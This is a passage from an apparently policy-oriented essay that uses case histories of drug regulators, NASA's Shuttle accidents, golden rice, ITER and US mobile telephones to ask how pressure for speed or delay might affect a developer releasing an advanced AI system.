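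Agencies also hurry without apparent outside pressure. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) looked at approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than twice its share if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before major national holidays.

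Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects after approval. They attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", in which staff try to finish their work before a natural break. Internal deadlines can create pressure on their own, as with launch schedules at NASA. A developer with patient customers and no rivals could still rush a safety report because the financial year was ending.

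### When the government itself wants speed

In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promised reviews in one to two months for drugs that served national priorities. The main push for speed came from the agency's head, Marty Makary, and the government he served. One criterion was whether the company would lower drug prices, although the FDA had traditionally avoided considering price, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026).

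The consumer group CSPI (2026) calculated that by June 2026 the agency had approved seven products under the programme, an average of 102 days after announcing their vouchers. That is much longer than the promised one to two months, so even a determined commissioner could not make reviews as short as he wanted. It is still well under the usual six months for a priority drug, though some companies may have submitted part of their data before receiving a voucher.

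Associated Press' *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* (2026) reports that employees and outside experts worried the programme was moving important choices from career scientists to political leaders. Senior members of Congress complained that the timelines were "absurdly short" for an agency that had just lost many staff to layoffs. A joint project could also see decisions move to political leaders if ministers were allowed to pick certain models for rapid release.

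CSPI also cites research on drugs that went through the FDA's older fast routes between 1997 and 2014. Their labels needed 38 percent more safety changes after approval than the labels of drugs given standard review. Drugs on fast routes often treat serious diseases and may be riskier to begin with, so faster review may not explain the whole difference. In an interview for ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market*, Woodcock said that patients with rare diseases are often "eager to accept more uncertainty".

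### The ten-day dispute over Elevidys

A regulator can face trouble for stopping a treatment that patients already have, even when people have died. Elevidys, made by the company Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. In 2025 two teenage boys died of acute liver injury after taking it. Another patient then died after receiving a different Sarepta gene therapy.

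On 18 July, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. That evening, PPMD (2025), an organisation of parents whose children have Duchenne, reported that the company had refused. Sarepta gave in a few days later. On 28 July, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could still walk.

The agency's official reason was that its investigation had found that Elevidys did not cause the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received it (he died on 7 June, according to CGTLive). The hold remained for patients who could no longer walk, because of the two deaths from liver injury, according to Value the Markets' *Sarepta will resume gene therapy shipments after FDA review*. The FDA therefore eased the restriction for the patients for whom the evidence of danger was weakest.

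Political pressure was intense in the same ten days. Bloomberg Government's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025) describes a campaign by conservative commentators, including the activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum, against Vinay Prasad, the official responsible for gene therapies. Prasad left the agency by the end of the month, though he returned in August. The investigation in Brazil and the campaign both gave the FDA a reason to lift the hold, so the dates do not show which persuaded it. Either way, other officials could see that they might lose their jobs if they ordered a halt.

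Parents of boys with Duchenne had already shown how well they could organise. MedShadow's *Patient Advocacy Groups* describes an FDA hearing in April 2016 on eteplirsen, an earlier Sarepta drug for the same disease. Hundreds of parents, advocates and boys with Duchenne attended. The agency's outside advisers voted that the company had not shown that the drug worked, but the FDA approved it that September.

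In the Elevidys case, the public knew about both the two boys who had died from the treatment and the boys who would lose the ability to walk without one that worked. The older theory predicts that the deaths would outweigh the other harm, but they did only for patients like the two who had died.

### Europe's first Covid vaccine

In December 2020, the EMA faced pressure from the governments it served. The German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer had applied at the start of the month to sell their Covid-19 vaccine in the European Union, and the EMA planned to complete its review at a meeting on 29 December. Britain and the United States approved the vaccine in the first half of the month, so Europeans could see people elsewhere being vaccinated while they waited.

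Hungary and Poland complained first. Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, said on public radio on 4 December that leaving the EU had made Britain "more able to take action", according to The National's *European Medicines Agency faces pressure to approve EU Covid-19 vaccine*. Germany then joined them, and its health minister, Jens Spahn, announced that the goal was approval before Christmas so that vaccinations could begin by the end of the year.

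On 15 December, the EMA announced an extra meeting on 21 December. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, welcomed the change and wrote that "every day counts". The vaccine was approved on 21 December, eight days before the original date, and most member states began vaccinating within a week.

The European Medicines Agency's *Extraordinary meeting of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2020) gives a technical reason for moving the meeting. The agency had received the extra information it had requested from the companies. It kept the 29 December meeting in case its experts needed longer. The agency's *Update on assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer BNT162b2 vaccine* (2020) adds that the pace depended on a "robust and complete" assessment. PMLive quotes a promise that the committee would finish only once the evidence was good enough to judge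 whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

The new data and the political pressure arrived together, so either could explain the earlier date. Most likely, officials were able to meet earlier because they had the data, and were willing to because of the pressure. Even with the data in hand on 15 December, they might have kept the meeting they had already scheduled between Christmas and New Year if nobody had pressed them. If Spahn had demanded a decision without the data, the agency could have replied that it had nothing to decide on.

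Nothing in the agency's announcements suggests that it dropped a check. It gave the vaccine a conditional authorisation, which required the companies to keep supplying results after approval, but they had applied for this before the date moved. The announcements can't rule out a loss of quality, because they would be unlikely to show whether tired reviewers had read the data less carefully. Keeping a meeting in reserve was still a sensible protection, since it let the EMA try for an early decision, as governments wanted, without committing to reach one.

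DW's *Germany hopeful of earlier EU vaccine approval* reports that pressure on the EU grew after British and American regulators approved the vaccine, though the EMA was not competing with them for anything. Their approvals showed that other experts considered the vaccine safe enough, so the EMA had to explain why Europeans should wait. A developer that released a medical AI system in stages would likewise have to explain the delay to people who did not yet have access.

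### How a sole developer would differ from a regulator

Unlike FDA reviewers, a sole AI developer's staff would be judging a product they built. They might own shares in the company, have spent years on the product and expect to become famous if it succeeds, so they would probably resist outside pressure less firmly than the reviewers do. The FDA's independence also has limits, because the companies it regulates provide much of its money. Their share of its scientific review budgets for medicines rose from 27 percent in 1993 to 75 percent in 2017, according to ProPublica.

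In a joint project, the member states would act as the drug company, the regulator and Congress at once. A government could separate these roles by giving a body outside the project the power to refuse a release, as the FDA can refuse a drug. The project's safety team could then miss a deadline without risking its budget.

Drug companies lobby regulators, and a sole developer's customers might lobby it too. But a regulator that wants a drug withdrawn may have to persuade the company that sells it, and Sarepta could refuse the FDA's first request because it owned the product. A joint project could withdraw its own model by switching it off. It would then face complaints from users with no company to organise them, though the AIDS protests show that users can sometimes organise themselves.

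The greatest difference between releasing a drug and releasing an AI system is who can get hurt. A faulty drug mainly harms the people who take it, so a dying patient can reasonably ask to take the risk, as ACT UP's members did. A patient who wants a dangerous AI system released is also asking everyone else to accept the danger. Hardly anyone protests against the approval of a drug for someone else's disease, but many people would have reason to object to the release of such a system, and polls suggest that they would start out in favour of caution.

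But the people a release would endanger may be as hard to identify as the people a delay would harm. The FDA's caution grew out of the harm thalidomide did to children who could be identified and photographed. To be as cautious before a comparable accident with AI, a developer would have to take its safety team's warnings as seriously as regulators take injured children.

A regulator is also careful because it expects to be blamed for its mistakes. In Carpenter's model, concern for its reputation makes the agency wait. If a drug injures a few hundred people, there will be an investigation and someone will lose their job. Fear of blame is a weaker reason for an AI developer to guard against a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, because nobody would be left to hold it responsible. A sole developer would need some other reason to wait when facing risks that severe, while hearing complaints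 about the delay every day.

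## Public programmes that hurried and public programmes that waited

The American space agency NASA operated the Space Shuttle and also decided when each flight was ready. It therefore had to judge its own product, as a sole AI developer does and a drug regulator does not. NASA hurried, and lost two Shuttles and fourteen astronauts. Other technologies that depended on public decisions have been delayed by a decade or more with little protest, including a rice that could prevent blindness, an international fusion reactor and the American mobile telephone network.

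### Why NASA needed so many flights

NASA won approval for the Shuttle in 1972 by promising Congress a reusable vehicle that would make spaceflight routine and cheap. It could be cheap only if it flew often, because most of the fleet's running costs were fixed. If, for example, staff and buildings cost $2 billion a year and each flight added $50 million, a flight would cost about $133 million at 24 flights a year and about $272 million at nine. Congress would want to know why the cost per flight had doubled.

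In July 1982, President Reagan added to the Shuttle's customers by making it the main launcher for military and civilian government missions. Satellite companies had also booked flights, and scientists were waiting to send probes to the planets. All of them had a payload and a launch date, so they could see exactly what they would lose from a delay.

After the first accident, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, compared NASA's plans with what the agency could do.

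| Measure | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| An early plan | About 52 |
| NASA's 1985 target for 1990 | 24 |
| Schedule for 1986 | 15 |
| Limit of the two training simulators | 12 to 15 |
| Flown in 1985 | 9 |

Even nine flights strained the system, and the commission doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission said the country's dependence on the Shuttle had created "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". It advised the government not to rely on a single launcher again.

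That advice counts against the expectation that a monopoly gives a developer more time. NASA was close to the sole supplier of launches for American government payloads, but it could not slow down. Customers whose flights slipped had nowhere else to go, so NASA had to deal with every delay itself.

### What the schedule did to crews, parts and decisions

Training suffered because it was the last step in preparing for a flight. If engineers finished a flight's software late, the crew had less time to practise with it. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that two crews due to fly in 1986 would have needed an impossible number of hours in the simulator. He said somebody would have had to speak up and ask for a delay.

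Spare parts ran short as well. NASA had received only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed to support 12 flights a year, partly because managers had repeatedly postponed parts purchases to pay for more urgent work. Technicians took parts from one Shuttle to repair another, and 45 of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger required before its last flight came from other Shuttles. Each swap doubled the work and added a risk of damage.

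Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.

Customers and politicians added to the strain, though not always by asking NASA to hurry. When the owner of one communications satellite asked to fly three months later, NASA had to change the cargo of four flights. It also added two members of Congress, Jake Garn and Bill Nelson, to two crews at a late stage. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, testified that his staff had complained about late changes but that the "political advantages" outweighed their objections.

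The pace also left less time to learn from each flight. NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that mission's booster rockets and found that hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals. On 28 January, gas escaped past a seal of the same kind, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The inspectors' findings never reached the formal review, though they might not have changed managers' minds, because managers had known about eroded seals for some time and had come to accept them.

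The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch that morning, and everyone who played a key part in the decision swore that no one had. Outside demand had shaped the schedule years earlier, through a promise to Congress and a list of bookings, and by 1986 NASA's own managers were enforcing it. An investigator who looked only for a direct request from a government official would miss this kind of pressure.

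Rushing also hurt the Shuttle's customers. NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident. At the 1985 rate, it would have flown 24 times in that period. President Reagan also ended its business of launching private satellites.

### How much of the hurry came from Ariane

NASA did have a competitor in the 1980s. European governments had developed the Ariane rocket so that they would not depend on American launchers. It first flew in December 1979 and soon won a large share of the market for launching commercial satellites. NASA kept the Shuttle's prices low to compete, which made sense only if the Shuttle flew often. Competition may also explain why NASA usually let customers change their launch dates and never charged them the penalties it could have.

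Ariane can't have been the original cause, because NASA promised frequent flights several years before Ariane existed. It also didn't compete for the American military's satellites, which Reagan's policy kept on the Shuttle. The commission's chapter on schedule pressure doesn't mention Ariane.

Rivalry and demand are nearly impossible to separate in the case of the satellite companies. NASA had reason to please a company that had booked a launch, and more reason if that company could launch its next satellite on Europe's Ariane rocket. Without Ariane, NASA would probably have found it easier to refuse such customers, but it would still have had the government's payloads to launch and its promise to Congress to keep.

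### Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

The second accident, the loss of Columbia, is better evidence about pressure without a rival, because competition with the Soviet Union had ended more than a decade earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes that competition as the most important political support for NASA's human spaceflight.

NASA's work got no easier after it lost its rival. It kept its ambitions but could not get larger budgets without the Cold War to justify its projects. The Shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 people in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002.

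Much of the missing money went to the International Space Station, which was late and over budget. In 2001, NASA adopted a plan to win back the trust of the White House and Congress. Under the plan, NASA would launch Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. The date came out of a planning exercise and was realistic at the time. But the board describes NASA as "on probation", and if it missed the date, it risked losing support for expanding the station any further.

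By late summer 2002, meeting the date required ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers cut some tests, planned work over the holidays and arranged to hire a third shift. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. In December, the programme estimated that Node 2 would most probably fly between 19 March and 19 April, after the target date, but NASA kept the target and was taking extra risks to meet it.

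A delay of one or two months would have done little harm to anyone waiting to use the station. Europe and Japan had laboratories to attach, but they had already waited years. The White House and Congress wanted NASA to prove that it could keep to a schedule and a budget. That demand differs from a patient's demand for a drug and is in some ways harder to meet, because a late delivery counts as a failure even if nobody needed the product yet.

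The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager had denied the pressure existed, while the people doing the work reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The board believed the workers. NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, had often mentioned the February date, and he answered "Absolutely" when a reporter asked whether he felt some accountability for the accident (SpaceRef, 2003, *Transcript of NASA Press Conference on the Space Shuttle Columbia*).

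In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam broke off a Space Shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the Shuttle's boosters. Managers asked for an explanation but set the due date after the next launch, then moved it to after Columbia's launch. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked about the foam mostly because of how it might affect the next launch. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

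The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" such decisions. Foam had hit Shuttles throughout the programme without destroying one, so managers might have been just as complacent without a deadline. The deadline gave them another reason not to look closely, because a serious finding could have stopped the next flight.

### Golden rice

Golden rice has been delayed for more than twenty years. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists produced a prototype in 1999 and expected farmers to have the first varieties by 2002. But the rice needed special permission because it is genetically modified, and environmental groups campaigned against it.

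*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice, based on the pessimistic version of earlier forecasts. This figure combines years lost to early death with years lived with blindness or illness, so it is not a count of deaths. Without discounting, the loss is about 2 million healthy years, or 204,000 a year.

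They also worked out how worried a government would have to be to refuse the rice. In their model, the rice brings a net benefit B, but the government fears an additional cost G, such as environmental damage or a political backlash. If it approves the rice now, it expects B − G. If it waits, it eventually learns whether the fear was justified and approves the rice only if it was not. The fear has a probability q of proving groundless, the answer arrives at an average rate of h a year, and future benefits lose value at a rate μ. Waiting is worth qBh/(μ + h), so the government should wait if

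G > B(1 − qh/(μ + h))

For India, B is $2.76 billion. If q is 0.5, h is 0.1 (an average wait of ten years) and μ is about 0.03, the threshold is $1.7 billion. The Indian government therefore behaved as if approving the rice carried a hidden cost of at least $1.7 billion, about 85 times the cost of introducing it.

According to the formula, opponents have the most influence when officials expect an answer soon. If officials expect one within about a year (h = 1), the threshold falls to $1.4 billion, because less is lost in a short wait. Opponents therefore benefit from raising a new concern just before a decision. Officials can keep postponing for years this way, as a developer might if each new round of safety tests seemed about to settle the matter.

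The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption that the rice was ready in 2002. Critics, including the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, argue that breeding problems caused much of the delay. The first version contained little beta-carotene, a much richer one appeared only in 2005, and a leading candidate later gave disappointing yields in field trials. If a suitable variety had been ready in 2010, opposition would explain only two of the ten years of delay, or about 400,000 lost healthy years at the average rate. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, replied to their critics and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years.

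Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* publicised the 2014 estimate of the loss and blamed campaigners for it. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to drop its opposition, but most governments still did not hurry.

The Philippines went furthest. Its regulators permitted commercial planting in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about its environmental effects. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the ban was still in force in December 2025, while the Supreme Court considered PhilRice's appeal.

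Accounts from 2026 leave the legal position unclear. In June, Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) referred to Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the country's rules for modified crops, but did not report a final decision on the ban. In July, ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) announced a successful pilot harvest of golden rice, although its headline refers to a different kind of rice.

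The children who might benefit are mostly poor and under five, and no parent can know that this rice would have saved their child's sight. Opponents are easier to organise than these families. MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers and scientists that took the case to court, fears that modified seeds will leave small farmers in debt and dependent on corporations. It also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and needs a social rather than a technical remedy.

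Modified corn has done much better in the same country. Farmers grew it on about 11,000 hectares two decades ago and on 741,000 in 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin. *The Future of Food and Law II* (ISAAA, 2026) describes a workshop where an economist said the corn had raised productivity by 30 percent on average. ISAAA promotes such crops, but farmers' decisions to plant the corn support the claim. Farmers and seed companies profit from the corn, whereas golden rice mainly benefits children who neither grow nor buy it. The comparison is imperfect because most of the corn feeds animals, so consumers have less reason to worry about it.

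### ITER

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how much delay governments will accept from a project they own together. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms and could one day provide electricity without carbon emissions. As a step towards commercial reactors, ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power that goes into the fuel, but it will not supply any electricity.

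China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006 to build an experimental fusion reactor. They expected the first experiments in 2016. Managers later moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 they proposed 2034, although with a more complete machine. Planners had put the cost at about €5 billion, but by most estimates it passed €20 billion.

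The members did complain. The US Congress withheld almost all of the US contribution for 2008, and in 2015 the members appointed a new director after a highly critical review of the management. But they kept paying, and no government seriously tried to force an early start.

The simplest explanation is that the reactor was not finished. Some of its huge steel sections were the wrong shape, and cooling pipes cracked. Nobody could have supplied a working reactor within a year, even if a minister had demanded one. If the reactor had been complete and its director had refused to switch it on for ten years, the members might have reacted very differently.

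Another explanation is that ITER's members benefited while they waited. They contribute mostly components built by their own companies, so each member gets contracts, jobs and technical knowledge long before the reactor runs. An AI project could similarly give its members work on chips and data centres that would continue during a safety delay.

ITER's eventual beneficiaries also have little reason to protest. Commercial fusion power would need at least one more generation of reactors, so people who might get cheap electricity from it in 2060 cannot tell how much a delay in 2024 harmed them. For most of ITER's life, no rival was close. Private fusion companies have since raised billions of dollars and promised much earlier results, yet ITER's managers still proposed a date of 2034.

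### Late mobile telephones

Americans lost a great deal by getting mobile telephones late, and hardly anyone protested. AT&T proposed a cellular network to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1971, and Motorola demonstrated a handheld telephone in 1973. The FCC, which controls the use of radio frequencies, spent years deciding which frequencies to allot to cellular service and which companies should run it. Commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983, after Japan in 1979 and Scandinavia in 1981.

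The economist Jerry Hausman estimated the loss from the delay of mobile service in a 1997 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*. He used data on prices and subscribers to work out how much more people would have paid for the service than they did. Someone who would pay $100 a month and pays $60 gains $40, and loses that $40 in every month of delay. Across all users, the loss came to tens of billions of dollars a year.

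The total depends on how quickly mobile service would have grown if it had started earlier. The first handheld model on sale cost almost $4,000, and one from the mid-1970s would hardly have been cheaper. A year of delay at the start therefore deprived few people of a mobile phone right away. It mainly postponed the years when the phones became cheap and tens of millions of people bought them.

In 1976, some 3,700 people were on the waiting list for AT&T's older car-telephone service in New York, which had room for about 545 customers. But they were not organised, and they could still use an ordinary telephone. Most other Americans did not miss mobile service because they had never tried it. Even the industry underestimated its value. According to a much-repeated story, consultants told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 mobile users in the United States by 2000. The actual number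 was more than 100 million.

Companies had more influence than future users, but they wanted different things. AT&T wanted to build the network, smaller radio companies feared that it would monopolise the business, and television broadcasters wanted to keep the frequencies. The argument over who should get the profits lasted for years, and there was no service during that time.

### Which delays people tolerated

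The Shuttle needs two columns in the table because its circumstances changed so much between the accidents.

| | Shuttle in the 1980s | Shuttle in 2003 | Golden rice | ITER | Mobile telephones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised benefit | Cheap, routine access to space | A space station | Less blindness and death | Clean energy, eventually | Calls from anywhere |
| Organised claimants | Military, satellite companies, Congress | White House and Congress | Few among those who would benefit | Member governments, which also gained from construction | Companies with conflicting aims |
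| Working product | Yes | Yes | Disputed for much of the delay | No | Yes, by the 1970s |
| Promised date | Yes | Yes | Only a forecast | Yes, repeatedly | No |
| Comparison close at hand | Ariane | None | None | Private projects, recently | Japan and Scandinavia |
| Rival supplier | Ariane, for commercial satellites | None | None | Private companies, recently | None in the United States |
| Schedule | Hurried | Hurried | More than 20 years late | 18 years late | About 10 years late |

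A working product seems necessary for strong pressure but not sufficient. ITER had no working product, and its members could do little except wait. But the United States had working mobile telephones for about a decade before it had a commercial network, and golden rice stayed off the market even after Philippine regulators had approved it.

Both Shuttle programmes and ITER had promised dates, and ITER missed several. NASA expected to lose political support if Node 2 flew late, whereas ITER's members usually agreed to another date. Announcing a release date therefore puts pressure on an AI developer mainly if someone who controls its budget will treat a delay as a failure.

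Having someone else to compare with explains the least about which programmes hurried and which waited. Americans tolerated the wait for mobile telephones although people in Tokyo already had them, and NASA hurried in 2003 with nobody to compare itself with. A comparison may matter only when people can see it. Few Americans in 1981 had seen anyone use a mobile telephone in Stockholm, but Germany demanded an earlier decision on Europe's Covid vaccine after watching vaccinations begin abroad.

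Pressure from organised groups harmed by delay is the explanation that best fits which programmes hurried and which waited. The military and Congress could punish NASA for missing its schedule, and AIDS patients could surround the drug regulator's offices. ITER's members were at least as powerful, but they still received contracts when the reactor was late. Famous scientists supported golden rice, but they were not at risk of the blindness it was meant to prevent, and the families who would have benefited did not campaign.

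However, golden rice also had strong opponents, and the Shuttle had few. Governments may have delayed the rice because its beneficiaries were silent, because its critics were loud, or both, and we cannot tell which from this history. The cause matters for AI because governments and patients could demand that a sole developer release it while a frightened public demanded delay. None of these programmes faced strong organised pressure in both directions from people with so much to gain or lose.

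### Programmes that nobody investigated

These histories are too few to show how often demand makes a public body hurry. The two Shuttle cases share an agency, a vehicle and a habit of agreeing to difficult requests, so they are not really independent. Both also involved powerful claimants, a working product and a promised date, so we cannot tell whether NASA would have hurried if any one of these had been missing.

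Disasters also leave much better records than successes. After each accident, investigators questioned staff under oath or in confidence, collected emails and looked specifically for schedule pressure. Nobody does this for a programme that hurried and turned out well. Suppose 100 programmes rush and five end in disaster. A historian who reads only the five inquiries will find haste in every one and may conclude that haste usually leads to disaster. But if five of every 100 patient programmes also end in disaster, haste made no difference to the risk.

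The Space Shuttle flew 113 times, up to and including Columbia's last mission, and 111 of those flights returned safely. Crews, engineers and managers worked under pressure on many of the 113 flights. The pressure probably raised the risk, but the accident reports cannot show by how much.

Quiet delays are even easier to forget. Economists happened to estimate what people lost because golden rice and mobile telephones came late, but other inventions may have arrived years late without anyone estimating the loss. A fairer study would list every large public programme begun in a given period and record who was waiting and what date they had been given, before checking which programmes hurried. People who never knew they were waiting would still be hard to count.
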